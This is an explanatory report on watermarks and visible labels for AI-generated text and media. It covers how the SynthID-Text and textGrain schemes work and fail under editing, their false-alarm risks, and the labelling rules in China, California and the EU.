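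Including a disclaimer in the copied text keeps users from losing it by accident when they paste an answer into an email. They can still delete it in a second, and the next person who quotes a sentence from the email will probably leave it out. Anyone can also forge the notice by typing it under something a person wrote. Even an intact notice may have little effect, since Gallegos and colleagues found that labels did not make AI-written messages less persuasive.

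### A secret split of the vocabulary

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability and draws one at random. A statistical watermark influences that draw. The simplest scheme, described in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), works like this if each token is a whole word:

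1. The software combines a secret key with the preceding word and uses the result to pick half of the vocabulary as favoured words.
2. It raises the scores of the favoured words slightly, and the model draws the next word.
3. The new word produces a different split for the next step, so no word is favoured throughout the text.
4. A detector with the same key later repeats the split at every position and counts the favoured words. It doesn't need the model.

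Text written without the key should contain about as many favoured words as unfavoured ones. The detector measures how far a passage departs from that:

z = (number of favoured words − γT) ÷ √(γ(1 − γ)T)

T is the number of words and γ is the favoured share of the vocabulary, here one half. Suppose a 200-word passage has 130 favoured words. About 100 would be expected by chance, so z = 30/√50, or about 4.2. If rewriting leaves only 115 favoured words, z = 15/√50, or about 2.1. A 50-word excerpt with the original 65% share has 32.5 favoured words on average, compared with 25 expected by chance, so z = 7.5/√12.5, which is also about 2.1.

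| Passage | z | Chance that unmarked text scores at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| 200 words, unedited | 4.2 | About 1 in 90,000 |
| 200 words, rewritten | 2.1 | About 1 in 59 |
| 50 words, unedited | 2.1 | About 1 in 59 |

These chances matter most to people who wrote their own text. If a university checked 10,000 honest essays and accused the author of any that scored at least 4.2, it would most likely accuse nobody. With a threshold of 2.1, it would accuse about 170 innocent students. Suppose 50 of 1,000 essays are AI-written, and students have edited those 50 down to an average score of 2.1. The lower threshold would flag about 25 of them and about 16 honest essays, so roughly four in ten accusations would be false.

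A score of 2.1 therefore doesn't justify an accusation. It is also just below 2.33, the threshold for a 1% false alarm rate, so a detector using that common threshold would report no watermark in either the rewritten passage or the excerpt.

Because z grows with the square root of the number of words, a quarter of the text gives half the score. Rewriting also halves the score when it removes half of the surplus of favoured words. This takes replacing fewer than half of the words, because each word's result depends on the word before it, so one replacement disturbs two results. If someone replaces 29% of the words at scattered places, only about half of the results (0.71 × 0.71) stay intact.

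### SynthID-Text's tournament

Google's SynthID-Text uses a secret key in a different way from the image watermark of the same name. It lets candidate words compete, as Dathathri and colleagues explain:

1. The software calculates a random-looking seed from the key and the last four tokens.
2. For each round of the tournament, the seed gives every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1.
3. The model draws candidates according to its usual probabilities. A tournament with three rounds needs eight, and a likely word can appear several times.
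4. The software pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the one with the higher score for that round goes through, and a random choice settles ties.
5. The winners meet in the next round, which uses a new set of scores. The last one left becomes the next token.

The detector recalculates the scores and averages them over all tokens and rounds. The average is about 0.5 for unmarked text and higher for marked text. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds in their experiments. Each round adds evidence but reduces the randomness left in the choice of token, so later rounds add less evidence.

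A one-round tournament shows why the watermark need not make any word more common overall. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example "The weather today was cold and", where either "overcast" or "grey" could come next. Suppose each has a 50% chance. The model draws two candidates, and half the time they are the same word. When they differ, the word with the higher score wins. If "overcast" scores 1 and "grey" scores 0, the chance of "overcast" rises to 75%. After other preceding words, the scores are reversed and the chance falls to 25%. Over many seeds, it averages 50%. Dathathri and colleagues call this version, with two candidates in each match, non-distortionary. Using more candidates in each match strengthens the watermark but somewhat reduces quality.

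The same example shows how much the watermark depends on choice. After one round, the winner's average score is

0.5 + 0.25 × (1 − chance that the two candidates are the same word)

This value is 0.625 when two words are equally likely, but only about 0.505 when the model is 99% sure of the next word. The excess over 0.5 is then about 25 times smaller, so a detector would need more than 600 times as many words to be equally confident. Text with only one likely continuation, such as the answer to "2 + 2 =", can't carry a hidden watermark.

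Google began watermarking text in the Gemini app and website in May 2024, as Google DeepMind announced in *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024). To test whether users would mind, Dathathri and colleagues watermarked part of Gemini's live traffic and found no significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across nearly 20 million responses. The experiment tested quality and did not measure how well the detector worked. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) points out that Google ran the experiment itself and reported only totals.

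### Short, edited and predictable text

Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two open models, because outsiders could not test Gemini or Claude. They gave each model 500 open-ended questions and generated every answer with and without the watermark. The watermark changed the prose no more than changing the random seed did. At a false alarm rate of 1%, the detector caught only 39% of watermarked passages of 200 tokens (about 150 English words) and 56% to 59% of those of 400 tokens.

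OpenAI reports better results for textGrain, its text watermark, which limits how much of the model's leeway in choosing words the mark may use. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, writes that on psychology text, again at a 1% false alarm target, the detector found about 80% of 200-token passages and 95% of 400-token ones. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, because OpenAI tested its own system, and Nemecek and colleagues used a simple average of the scores rather than the trained detector that Google also offers.

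The fall to 17% in Rijo's headline is plausible even for such a modest edit, because the windows of tokens used for detection overlap. In a scheme like SynthID-Text, each result depends on a token and the four before it, so changing a quarter of the tokens at scattered places leaves only 0.75⁵, or about 24%, of the results intact.

Changes concentrated in one part of a text do less harm, because long stretches remain as the model wrote them. Google DeepMind found that its mark survives cropping, a few changed words and mild paraphrasing, but that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence. Anthropic expects Claude's mark to survive light editing but not a complete rewrite. In theory, no text watermark can do much better. Delbianco, Tohmé and Acciarri (2026), in *Watermarking*, start from the result that a strong watermark is impossible against someone who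 keeps adapting their attempts to remove it.

Making a text watermark more robust also makes it easier to exploit for false attribution, according to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026). If a mark survives small edits, someone can insert an offensive claim into a harmless marked answer and use the detector's result to blame the AI company.

Watermarks are barely detectable in code. On 364 programming problems, Nemecek and colleagues' detector gave a marked program a higher score than an unmarked one only 55% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. Most programs were short, and between 25% and 31% were identical with and without the watermark. Many Claude users had complained that watermarking would spoil their code. In this test, the share of programs that worked fell by about three percentage points on one model and did not fall measurably on the other.

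### False alarms outside the textbook

The one-in-90,000 figure assumes that the text behaves like a series of coin tosses, but real text repeats phrases, and a company applies the same key to everything it checks. Dao, Wu and colleagues (2026) show why the key matters in *Are AI Watermarks Valid?*. Suppose that nine keys in ten never flag human writing and the tenth flags 10% of it. The advertised false alarm rate would be the average across keys, 1%, but a company that drew the tenth key would wrongly flag one human-written text in ten for as long as it used that key.

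Researchers tried 1,000 keys for each of several watermarks, with an advertised false alarm rate of 1%. For textGrain, which they had to rebuild from OpenAI's technical report, the average rate stayed near 1%, but some keys went well above it. SynthID's trained detector, like the detectors for image watermarks, keeps to its advertised rate only on material similar to the unmarked sample used to set its threshold. On Python code, every key exceeded that rate. The worst rates passed 40%, for SynthID on code and for an image watermark on screenshots of web pages. Google and Anthropic may calibrate their detectors differently, and neither has published how.

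Dao and colleagues propose a stricter threshold for watermarks whose false alarm rate is correct on average over keys. To keep the overall risk at 1%, a company could set a threshold that unmarked text reaches once in 40,000 times on average over keys. At most one key in 200 could then have a false alarm rate above one in 200. In the simple scheme, the threshold is a score of about 4.1, which the unedited passage above would still reach. A text with 65% favoured words needs about 180 words to reach that score on average, and one edited down to 57.5% needs about 730. The correction does not work for SynthID's trained detector, and Dao and colleagues advise against using such detectors where a false alarm would do serious harm.

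A correct detection can also support a false accusation. Anthropic says its mark cannot distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. If Claude translates a press release that a person wrote, the translation carries the mark because Claude chose every word of it. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the same concern about releases that Claude only tidies up, though Anthropic expects plain proofreading to leave too few of Claude's words to detect. According to The Decoder (2024), OpenAI held back an earlier text watermark in 2024 partly because it worried about non-native English speakers who use ChatGPT to improve their writing. OpenAI also called the detector "trivial" to bypass.

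### Which chatbots mark their text

OpenAI has since changed its approach because of the European Union's AI Act, which requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine. Around 190 organisations have signed the EU's voluntary code on how to do this. Three of the best-known chatbot makers now have a text watermark in use or on the way.

| Service | Text watermark | Where it applies | Who can run the detector |
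|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | SynthID-Text, since 2024 | App and website | No public tool as of September 2026 |
| Claude | A version of SynthID-Text, since August 2026 | Worldwide, including access through cloud partners | Eligible bodies such as regulators, fact-checkers and universities, and some businesses |
| ChatGPT and Codex | textGrain, announced in October 2026 | Eligible users in the EU | Approved researchers and expert organisations |
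| OpenAI's API | textGrain, if the customer turns it on | Worldwide | Approved researchers and expert organisations |

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now also lists older models, as far back as Opus 3. For six of them, the mark may be unreliable when a developer changes the settings that control randomness. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection early technologies with significant limitations. Meta and Microsoft have also signed the European code, but this does not show that Meta AI or Copilot already marks its text.

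Outsiders can sometimes test for a watermark without the key. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) found no sign of SynthID-Text in a Gemini model accessed through the developer API. This result is consistent with Google's statement that it watermarked only text from the app and website.

*Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) tests Claude for a statistical watermark. Desyatirikov asked the model to copy a 40-digit number and then choose one of four fruits, varying only the last digit. If a watermark depends on the preceding tokens, the choice of fruit should change with that digit. In September 2026, the share of answers naming the fruit the model usually chose varied by 57 percentage points across digits on Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic listed as watermarked, and by only 7 and 12 points on two models not yet listed. But Fable refused 44% of the requests,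 and more often for some digits than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set beforehand.

The evidence was better in November, by which time Anthropic had added both of the other models to its list. On one of them, Sonnet 5, the same prompts now produced a variation of 47 points, in a pattern close to Fable's and without any refusals. The other, Haiku 4.5, still showed no such pattern. Desyatirikov considers a watermark the most plausible explanation for Fable's pattern, though an open model with no watermark produced a variation just as large. The change in Sonnet 5 is harder to explain without a watermark, but only Anthropic's detector could confirm that a given answer carries one.

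### Whether a notice and a watermark help each other

The watermark helps in one common case, when someone pastes a long answer without its notice and changes little. In the simple scheme, a 400-word answer with 65% favoured words scores 6.0, which is strong evidence even without the notice. The notice helps more with short factual answers and code, which offer few word choices for a watermark, as long as users keep it.

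Ordinary editing often defeats the notice and the watermark together. Quoting 50 words from that 400-word answer removes the notice and lowers the watermark score from 6.0 to 2.1. Paraphrasing the whole answer is likely to remove the notice and weaken the watermark. Copying a long passage is the closest text equivalent to taking a screenshot, which usually removes only one of a picture's hidden layers.

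The watermark also can't yet replace a missing notice, because ordinary readers have no detector. A website could in principle check each post and add a label, as some platforms do for pictures. But OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have no shared detector for text, and each company's key detects only its own watermark. The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* notes that under the AI Act, turning a hidden mark into a visible notice is largely the publisher's job. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg adds that the duty to disclose does not apply when a responsible human editor has genuinely reviewed the text.

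A watermark can still back up a notice that somebody doubts. If a long post ends with "written by Claude", a positive result from Anthropic's detector supports the claim that Claude was involved. A negative result doesn't show that the notice is false, because the poster may have reworded the text. Neither layer helps much with a short passage that has lost its notice, so a teacher or editor who suspects AI has to ask for drafts and sources.

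## Three laws that ask for both kinds of mark: China, California and the European Union

Until recently AI companies chose their own marks, so Google could make its logo optional and OpenAI could let subscribers download Sora videos without one. China made labels compulsory on 1 September 2025, and new rules in California and the European Union both took effect on 2 August 2026. All three require a hidden mark, but they differ on who must add a visible one. In China the duty falls mainly on the company that runs the AI service, and in the EU it falls on anyone who uses the service professionally to make a deepfake. In California nobody has to add a visible mark, but large AI companies must offer users one.

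### China: a label for viewers and a record in the file

The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) require companies that provide AI services to add both explicit labels, which users can clearly perceive, and implicit labels, which are in the file's data and hard to notice. This report calls them visible and hidden marks.

China requires a visible label from services that could confuse or mislead the public. The technical rules are in GB 45438-2025, the Standardization Administration of China's *Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (2025). Its examples include chatbots, voice cloning, face swapping, music generation and software that turns a description into a picture or video, so few popular services are exempt.

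A brand name like Sora's would not be enough. A written label on a picture or video must contain "AI" or the Chinese for "artificial intelligence", together with a word for "generated" or "synthetic". It has to be at an edge or corner, and the height of its characters must be at least 5% of the length of the picture's shortest side. On a video of 1920 by 1080 pixels, that is 54 pixels. A video must show the label in its opening frames for at least two seconds. (For sound, the Chinese text prints a gap between the Morse letters A and I, which the translation from Geopolitechs omits.)

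Such a label is easy to understand but also easy to remove. In a ten-second clip, a label that meets only the minimum appears for the first two seconds, so trimming those seconds removes it.

The compulsory hidden mark is a short text field in the file's metadata. It records whether AI made the content, which company produced it, which platform distributed it, and a reference number from each. The measures encourage companies to add a watermark, but the standard does not require one. The rules also do not require a public detector, which is hardly necessary for the metadata because any program that displays metadata can show the field.

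Companies don't have to sign this metadata. The standard has an optional field for information that protects the record's integrity, such as a digital signature. Without a signature like the one in C2PA metadata, someone can alter the record or add a false record to a genuine photograph, and the file will show no sign of tampering.

A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, much as Gemini's users can switch off the logo. The company must first make clear in its user agreement that the user is responsible for labelling, and must keep a log for at least six months. The copy must still carry the metadata, and anyone who publishes AI-generated content on a platform must declare it. The measures also ban people from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding labels, and from supplying tools to do so. On its face, the ban would cover the websites that erased Sora's logo.

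### How Chinese platforms choose a notice

Platforms have to check each file and display one of three notices beside the post:

1. The platform looks for the AI field in the metadata. If the field identifies the content as AI-generated, the notice states this as a fact.
2. If there is no such field but the uploader declares that the content is AI-generated, the notice tells viewers that it may be.
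3. If there is neither a field nor a declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, the notice tells viewers that it suspects AI generation.

In all three cases, the platform also writes its own name or code, a reference number and the content's status into the metadata. The standard uses 1 for AI-generated content, 2 for content that may be AI-generated, and 3 for suspected cases.

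Because of this, a visible mark can restore a hidden one. A screenshot of an AI-generated picture loses the metadata but keeps the text in the corner. When someone posts the screenshot, the platform's software reads the text, shows the third notice and writes a 3 into the new file. If another user downloads that file with its metadata and posts it elsewhere, the next platform can use that record.

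The order of the notices is harder to defend. Unsigned metadata, which anyone can write, leads to the firmest notice, while the uploader's admission leads only to a notice that the content "may be" AI-generated. Someone who wanted to discredit a real video could add the AI field to a copy before posting it, and the platform would state as fact that AI had made it. This would break the ban on forging, but the three steps would not catch it. The platform could ask the named company whether the reference number belonged to that video, but the measures do not require this.

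The standard also allows only one such record in each file, with space for one producer and one distributor. Unlike a C2PA manifest, the record therefore cannot hold a full history of edits.

### The first year of enforcement

The measures set no fines and leave penalties to other Chinese laws. Regulators announced their first big action in February 2026, more than five months after the rules took effect. They penalised 13,421 accounts and removed over 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI generated content* (2026). Li's *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (2026) reports that the action covered Weibo, Douyin, Kuaishou, Bilibili and WeChat.

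In April the regulator punished three services for failing to label content properly. GMT8 Press' *The Cyberspace Administration has lawfully dealt with websites and platforms* (2026) identifies them as the video editor CapCut, the Cat Box app and the Instant Dream AI website. The regulator's measures included official inquiries, orders to correct the faults, warnings and penalties for the individuals responsible. Xinhua's *Chinese internet platforms punished for AI-generated content labeling violations* (2026) does not mention a fine.

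Platforms' own labelling tools also seem to have needed work. In March, regulators directed 12 major platforms to test and improve their tools, according to Yicai Global (2026).

Later totals are much larger. In September, Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reported that a campaign had removed more than 5.61 million items and acted against over 49,000 accounts. Those figures cover the campaign's second stage. The first stage, which began in April, removed at least 6 million more items, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency's *中國網信辦整治AI應用亂象 已查處賬號4.9萬餘個* (2026). These totals reveal less about labels, however, because the campaign also targeted false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to minors, and a post can break those rules while carrying a correct AI label.

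Some evidence suggests that people evaded the labelling rules. In February the social network Xiaohongshu announced that users had repeatedly reported fake videos of public figures, some of which had no AI label. GMT8 Press' *Xiaohongshu* (2026) reports that the network would also restrict recommendations of unlabelled AI content. The announcement does not show how often people removed a label and how often they used software that had never added one.

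The number of violations that regulators missed is also unknown. According to Xinhua, people in China produced more than 2 billion AI-generated audio and video clips in 2025, or about 3,700 for every item removed in February. This ratio gives an idea of how much platforms have to check, but it is not a detection rate, because many of the clips presumably had labels and some of the removed items were not clips.

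### California: a compulsory hidden mark and an optional visible one

The *California AI Transparency Act* (SB 942, 2024) applies to companies whose generative AI systems are publicly accessible in the state and have more than a million monthly visitors or users. It covers pictures, video and sound. Its definition of a generative AI system still mentions text, but lawmakers removed text from the duties, as LexBlog points out. AB 853, an October 2025 amendment, delayed the Act's start from January to August 2026 and added duties for platforms and for makers of cameras and other recording devices.

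The Act calls the hidden mark a latent disclosure. As far as is feasible and reasonable, this mark must give the company's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link to a permanent web page. The company must also offer users the option of a visible mark, which the Act calls a manifest disclosure. A switch like Gemini's seems to meet that requirement.

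The company must offer the option of a visible mark for content that its system "created or altered", but a hidden mark is required only in content that the system created. A court that read this literally might not require a hidden mark in a photograph that AI had only retouched.

Each company must also provide a free tool for detecting its own system's output. The public must be able to upload a file or submit a link, and other software must be able to use the tool through an API. The tool must show what it finds about the system that made the content, but not personal information about the user. A company may reasonably limit access to address demonstrable risks to the security or integrity of its generative AI system.

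When Google's public detector opened in October 2026, it required users to sign in. That seems to conflict with the Act, which forbids companies to collect or retain personal information from people who use the tool, except the contact details of those who send feedback and agree to be contacted. Google could argue that signing in is a reasonable limit on access. But the Act allows limits for risks to the AI system, and someone who submits one picture over and over threatens the watermark rather than the system that generates pictures.

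California's Attorney General, city attorneys and county counsel can sue for $5,000 per violation, and each day in breach counts as a separate violation. A company that made one continuous mistake for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which a large AI company could easily afford. The Act doesn't make clear whether a court should instead count each unmarked file separately, in which case a thousand files would cost $5 million.

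Unlike the Chinese measures, the Act does not forbid ordinary users to remove marks. But when a business licenses an AI system from a large provider, the contract must require the business to keep the system capable of adding the hidden mark. The provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours of learning that the business has disabled this function.

### "Permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove"

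The Act requires both disclosures to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. No widely used mark is that hard to remove for everyone who might try. Free websites erased Sora's logo within seconds, a screenshot discards signed metadata, and regeneration or neural compression can destroy a watermark.

What a company must do therefore depends largely on what "technically feasible" means. On a strict reading, it must use the most durable kind of mark available. Metadata alone would not be enough for a picture, since a good watermark lasts longer. On a lenient reading, a company only has to make the kind of mark it chooses as durable as possible, and metadata might pass because no design can prevent a screenshot from discarding it. The strict reading seems better, because the lenient one would let a company comply by choosing a weak kind of mark.

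Another difficulty is that a watermark has little room for the information the hidden mark must convey. SynthID-O can store 136 bits in a picture, and a common type of unique identifier takes up 128 of them. The remaining eight bits could not correct the errors caused by the harshest edits in Google's tests, which left about 14 bits wrong.

A company that takes both requirements seriously will probably need metadata and a watermark, perhaps linked by a shorter identifier, although the Act never mentions watermarks or requires two hidden layers.

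The requirement also covers only removal, not forging. A mark that is very hard to remove from an AI-generated picture but easy to copy onto a real photograph could satisfy it.

### Platforms in 2027 and cameras in 2028

From 1 January 2027, California's rules will also apply to social networks, file-sharing sites, search engines and mass-messaging services with more than 2 million monthly users. These platforms will have to check for provenance data (information about origin or editing) that follows a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. When the data reliably indicates that AI generated or substantially altered the content, or that a camera captured it, the platform must clearly tell users and let them inspect the details.

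Platforms will also be forbidden to knowingly strip such data if they can technically avoid it. This could greatly change how platforms handle metadata, since all eight in The Washington Post's test stripped it from a Sora clip.

C2PA metadata very probably qualifies as data of this kind. SynthID may not, because Google designed it and controls its detector. If SynthID does not qualify, a platform could ignore the watermark in a screenshot that has lost its metadata, which is when the watermark is most useful.

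From the same date, websites that offer AI models for download must not knowingly offer a system that fails to add the disclosures the Act requires. This duty is an attempt to reach models that people run on their own computers, which Kherraz considered a basic weakness of AI watermarks, but it cannot reach copies already downloaded. The rule that counts each day as a separate violation covers AI companies, platforms and device makers, but not these websites.

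In 2028 the Act will extend to marks that certify real recordings. Cameras, phones and voice recorders first produced for sale in California from 1 January of that year must by default embed a hidden disclosure of the maker, the device, and the time and date. Manufacturers have to comply only as far as is feasible and consistent with widely adopted specifications. The Act does not require the secure hardware that Young and colleagues consider necessary for high confidence.

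### The European Union: two hidden layers from the provider

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, which supply AI systems, and deployers, which use them. Article 50(2) requires providers to mark generated or manipulated pictures, video, sound and text in a machine-readable format, so that software can detect AI involvement. It exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or do not substantially alter what the user supplies. Article 50(4) requires deployers to tell people that deepfakes and some published text were generated or manipulated by AI.

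The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, sets out how to comply. It is voluntary, but the law firm Jones Day expects it to become an important reference point (*European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice*, 2026). Signatories can rely on the code to show that they comply, while other companies have to convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July 2026, according to the Commission's web page *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*.

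The code is based on the view that no single technique is usually enough, so signatories must add both signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark to pictures, video, sound, and text inside files such as PDFs. They may also use fingerprints or logs of generated content, but not as a substitute for these marks. The code never names C2PA, but CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated content*, a picture-industry commentary, interprets the code's reference to "relevant standards" as including it.

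There are exceptions to the two-layer rule:

- **Free-form text,** such as a chatbot's answer, needs only a watermark because it cannot carry metadata. Text shorter than 200 tokens does not need a watermark either, so a short answer may have no mark at all.
- **Closed products** that are mainly instructive, and that prevent their output from leaving the device, need only one layer.
- **Alternative techniques** are acceptable if a company can prove that they work at least as well, and a single technique may be enough.

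The code's limit for text is ambitious, since Nemecek and colleagues' detector missed most watermarked passages of 200 tokens. The code allows for less reliable detection in short passages, and lets companies restrict text detectors to verified experts for now.

Three months earlier, *Transparency as Architecture* (2026) had criticised the AI Act for requiring marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable without defining those terms in practice. It argued that companies also lacked technical standards that could define them. The final code addresses part of this criticism. It lists edits that marks should withstand, including screenshots, mirroring, printing and scanning, and playing a recording aloud and re-recording it. Companies must also test for deliberate removal, copying and regeneration. The code does not set a maximum error rate, though, and companies can use their own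 tests until recognised ones exist.

Signatories judge the layers of marking together, so a screenshot that discards the metadata need not count as a failure if the detector can still read the watermark. This is sensible for disclosure, but accepting either mark also means a forger can succeed by faking just one of them.

Providers must make their best efforts to keep existing metadata when a user puts a marked file into their system. Their terms of use must also prohibit deliberate removal of metadata, although open-source developers only need to warn users about it. Signatories may not offer or advertise tools designed to get around the marks. The code only encourages platforms to preserve metadata, whereas California will require it.

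### The duty to provide a detector

The EU code also requires a free detector, and this detector must be open to the public if the public may see the content. Where feasible, the result must show whether it comes from metadata, a watermark or something else. This requirement would reduce the confusion Gemini caused when it mixed a watermark result with guesses. Users can also request a signed copy of the result that contains a hash of the file they checked. Such a copy would have helped The Intercept when Google could not reproduce its first answer about the White House picture.

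Providers must give fact-checkers, journalists, researchers, regulators and certain other groups unlimited free checks. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge others a reasonable fee for very large numbers of checks. The code allows safeguards against attackers, so a provider can limit what anonymous visitors do while giving verified newsrooms more access.

A company that replaces its detector must make sure the new one can still read old marks. If it stops offering its own detector without replacing it, it must give the software to the authorities. This could prevent a service's closure from leaving marked files that nobody can check, as Sora's might have done.

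By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make their detectors work together. They can agree on a common way for software to query the detectors, build a shared detector, or add a public "signpost" to the content (a mark that identifies which company's detector to use). They may also choose another solution that works comparably well.

That date applies only to interoperability. The code has no transition period for AI systems that were already on the market in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending the AI Act to give their providers extra time.

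The penalties for breaking Article 50 can be much higher than California's. Under Article 99 of the AI Act, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is the lower of the two.

### Visible labels from the deployer

The EU's rules for visible labels cover far less content than its rules for hidden marks. The AI Act requires visible labels on deepfakes, which it defines as AI-generated or manipulated pictures, sound or video that resemble existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. An AI-generated picture of a dragon needs hidden marks but no visible label, because it doesn't resemble anything that exists.

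Even a convincing deepfake can lawfully go without a label, because the definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. Someone who makes a fake hospital photograph of a politician and shares it as a private hobby may therefore have no duty under Article 50(4), though other laws may apply. The provider of the AI service does not have to add a visible label instead, and the code only encourages it to offer a button that adds one.

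Deployers must also label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest, unless the text has had either human review or editorial control and someone holds editorial responsibility for it. Uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime are also exempt. Artistic, satirical and fictional works need a disclosure that doesn't spoil the work, which could be, for example, a notice on a cinema ticket.

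Deployers can label most deepfakes with a common EU icon or with an equivalent design of their own built around the letters "AI". The icon has three official versions: a basic one with space for further information, one that adds the word "generated", and one that adds "modified". In user tests across several EU countries, people noticed all the designs, but the versions with an explanatory word did significantly better. The "modified" icon could also distinguish a retouched photograph from a generated one, which SynthID cannot do.

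The icon on a picture should be clearly visible without any action by the viewer, for example in the top right corner. A video needs it at the beginning and, where possible, at regular intervals, so that people who start watching late or see only a short excerpt can notice it. Repeating the icon protects better against trimming than China's two-second minimum. An audio deepfake needs a short spoken disclaimer at the start or another audible signal that the deployer has explained to the public.

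### "Multi-layered" without a layer for viewers

The "multi-layered" approach that the EU code calls for consists of the two hidden marks. Both are meant for software, so a viewer learns nothing from them until a person or a platform runs a check. A banknote, by contrast, combines marks for different users, with raised print for shoppers and infrared features for sorting machines.

*Transparency as Architecture* argues instead that Article 50(2) requires providers to label their output in a form people can understand as well as in one that machines can read. Article 50(2) itself mentions only a machine-readable format and detectability, but Article 50(5) gives this interpretation some support. It requires the information in the preceding paragraphs, including Article 50(2), to reach people clearly and no later than their first exposure to the content. Two hidden marks in a picture do not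 give that information to someone who scrolls past it.

The code resolves this by requiring clear detection results for people who want to verify the content. This reading is practical, since a label on every AI-generated logo or background would be a nuisance, but it makes "first exposure" depend on whether somebody decides to check. For most AI-generated content, the visible mark is optional and the hidden one compulsory, which is close to Google's current approach to pictures. Microsoft's researchers would probably approve, because they doubt the value of visible marks.

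| | China | California | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 September 2025 | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Media | Text, pictures, sound, video, virtual scenes | Pictures, sound, video | Text, pictures, sound, video |
| Visible mark | AI service adds it; user may request a copy without it | AI company offers it; user decides | Deployer adds it to deepfakes and some published text |
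| Hidden mark | Metadata; watermark encouraged | At least one, of no fixed type | Signed metadata and a watermark, under the code |
| Platforms | Must check metadata and show notices | From 2027, must show standard provenance data and not knowingly strip it | Encouraged to preserve metadata |
| Detector | No duty to offer one to the public | Free and public | Free; access to text detectors may be limited to experts |
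| Ban on removing marks | Applies to everyone, if malicious | Applies to large platforms from 2027 | Through providers' terms of use |
| Penalty | Set by other laws; warnings and orders so far | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |

These rules can work very differently for the same picture. Suppose a private user asks a large AI service for a realistic picture of a flooded railway station and posts it on a big social network in 2027. Another person then posts a screenshot of the picture.

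In China, the first post should have text in the corner and a platform notice. The screenshot keeps the text, so the platform should at least flag it as suspected AI-generated content. But if the first user had requested a copy without the visible label, the screenshot could lose every mark, because the service wasn't required to add a watermark.

In California, the picture would have a visible mark only if the user had chosen one. The network would have to disclose AI involvement in the first post if it found standard metadata. It might show no disclosure beside the screenshot, even if the pixels still contained a watermark.

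In the EU, the screenshot should still contain a readable watermark, and anyone could check it for free. But the private user would not have to label the picture, and Article 50 would not require the social network to look for the watermark.
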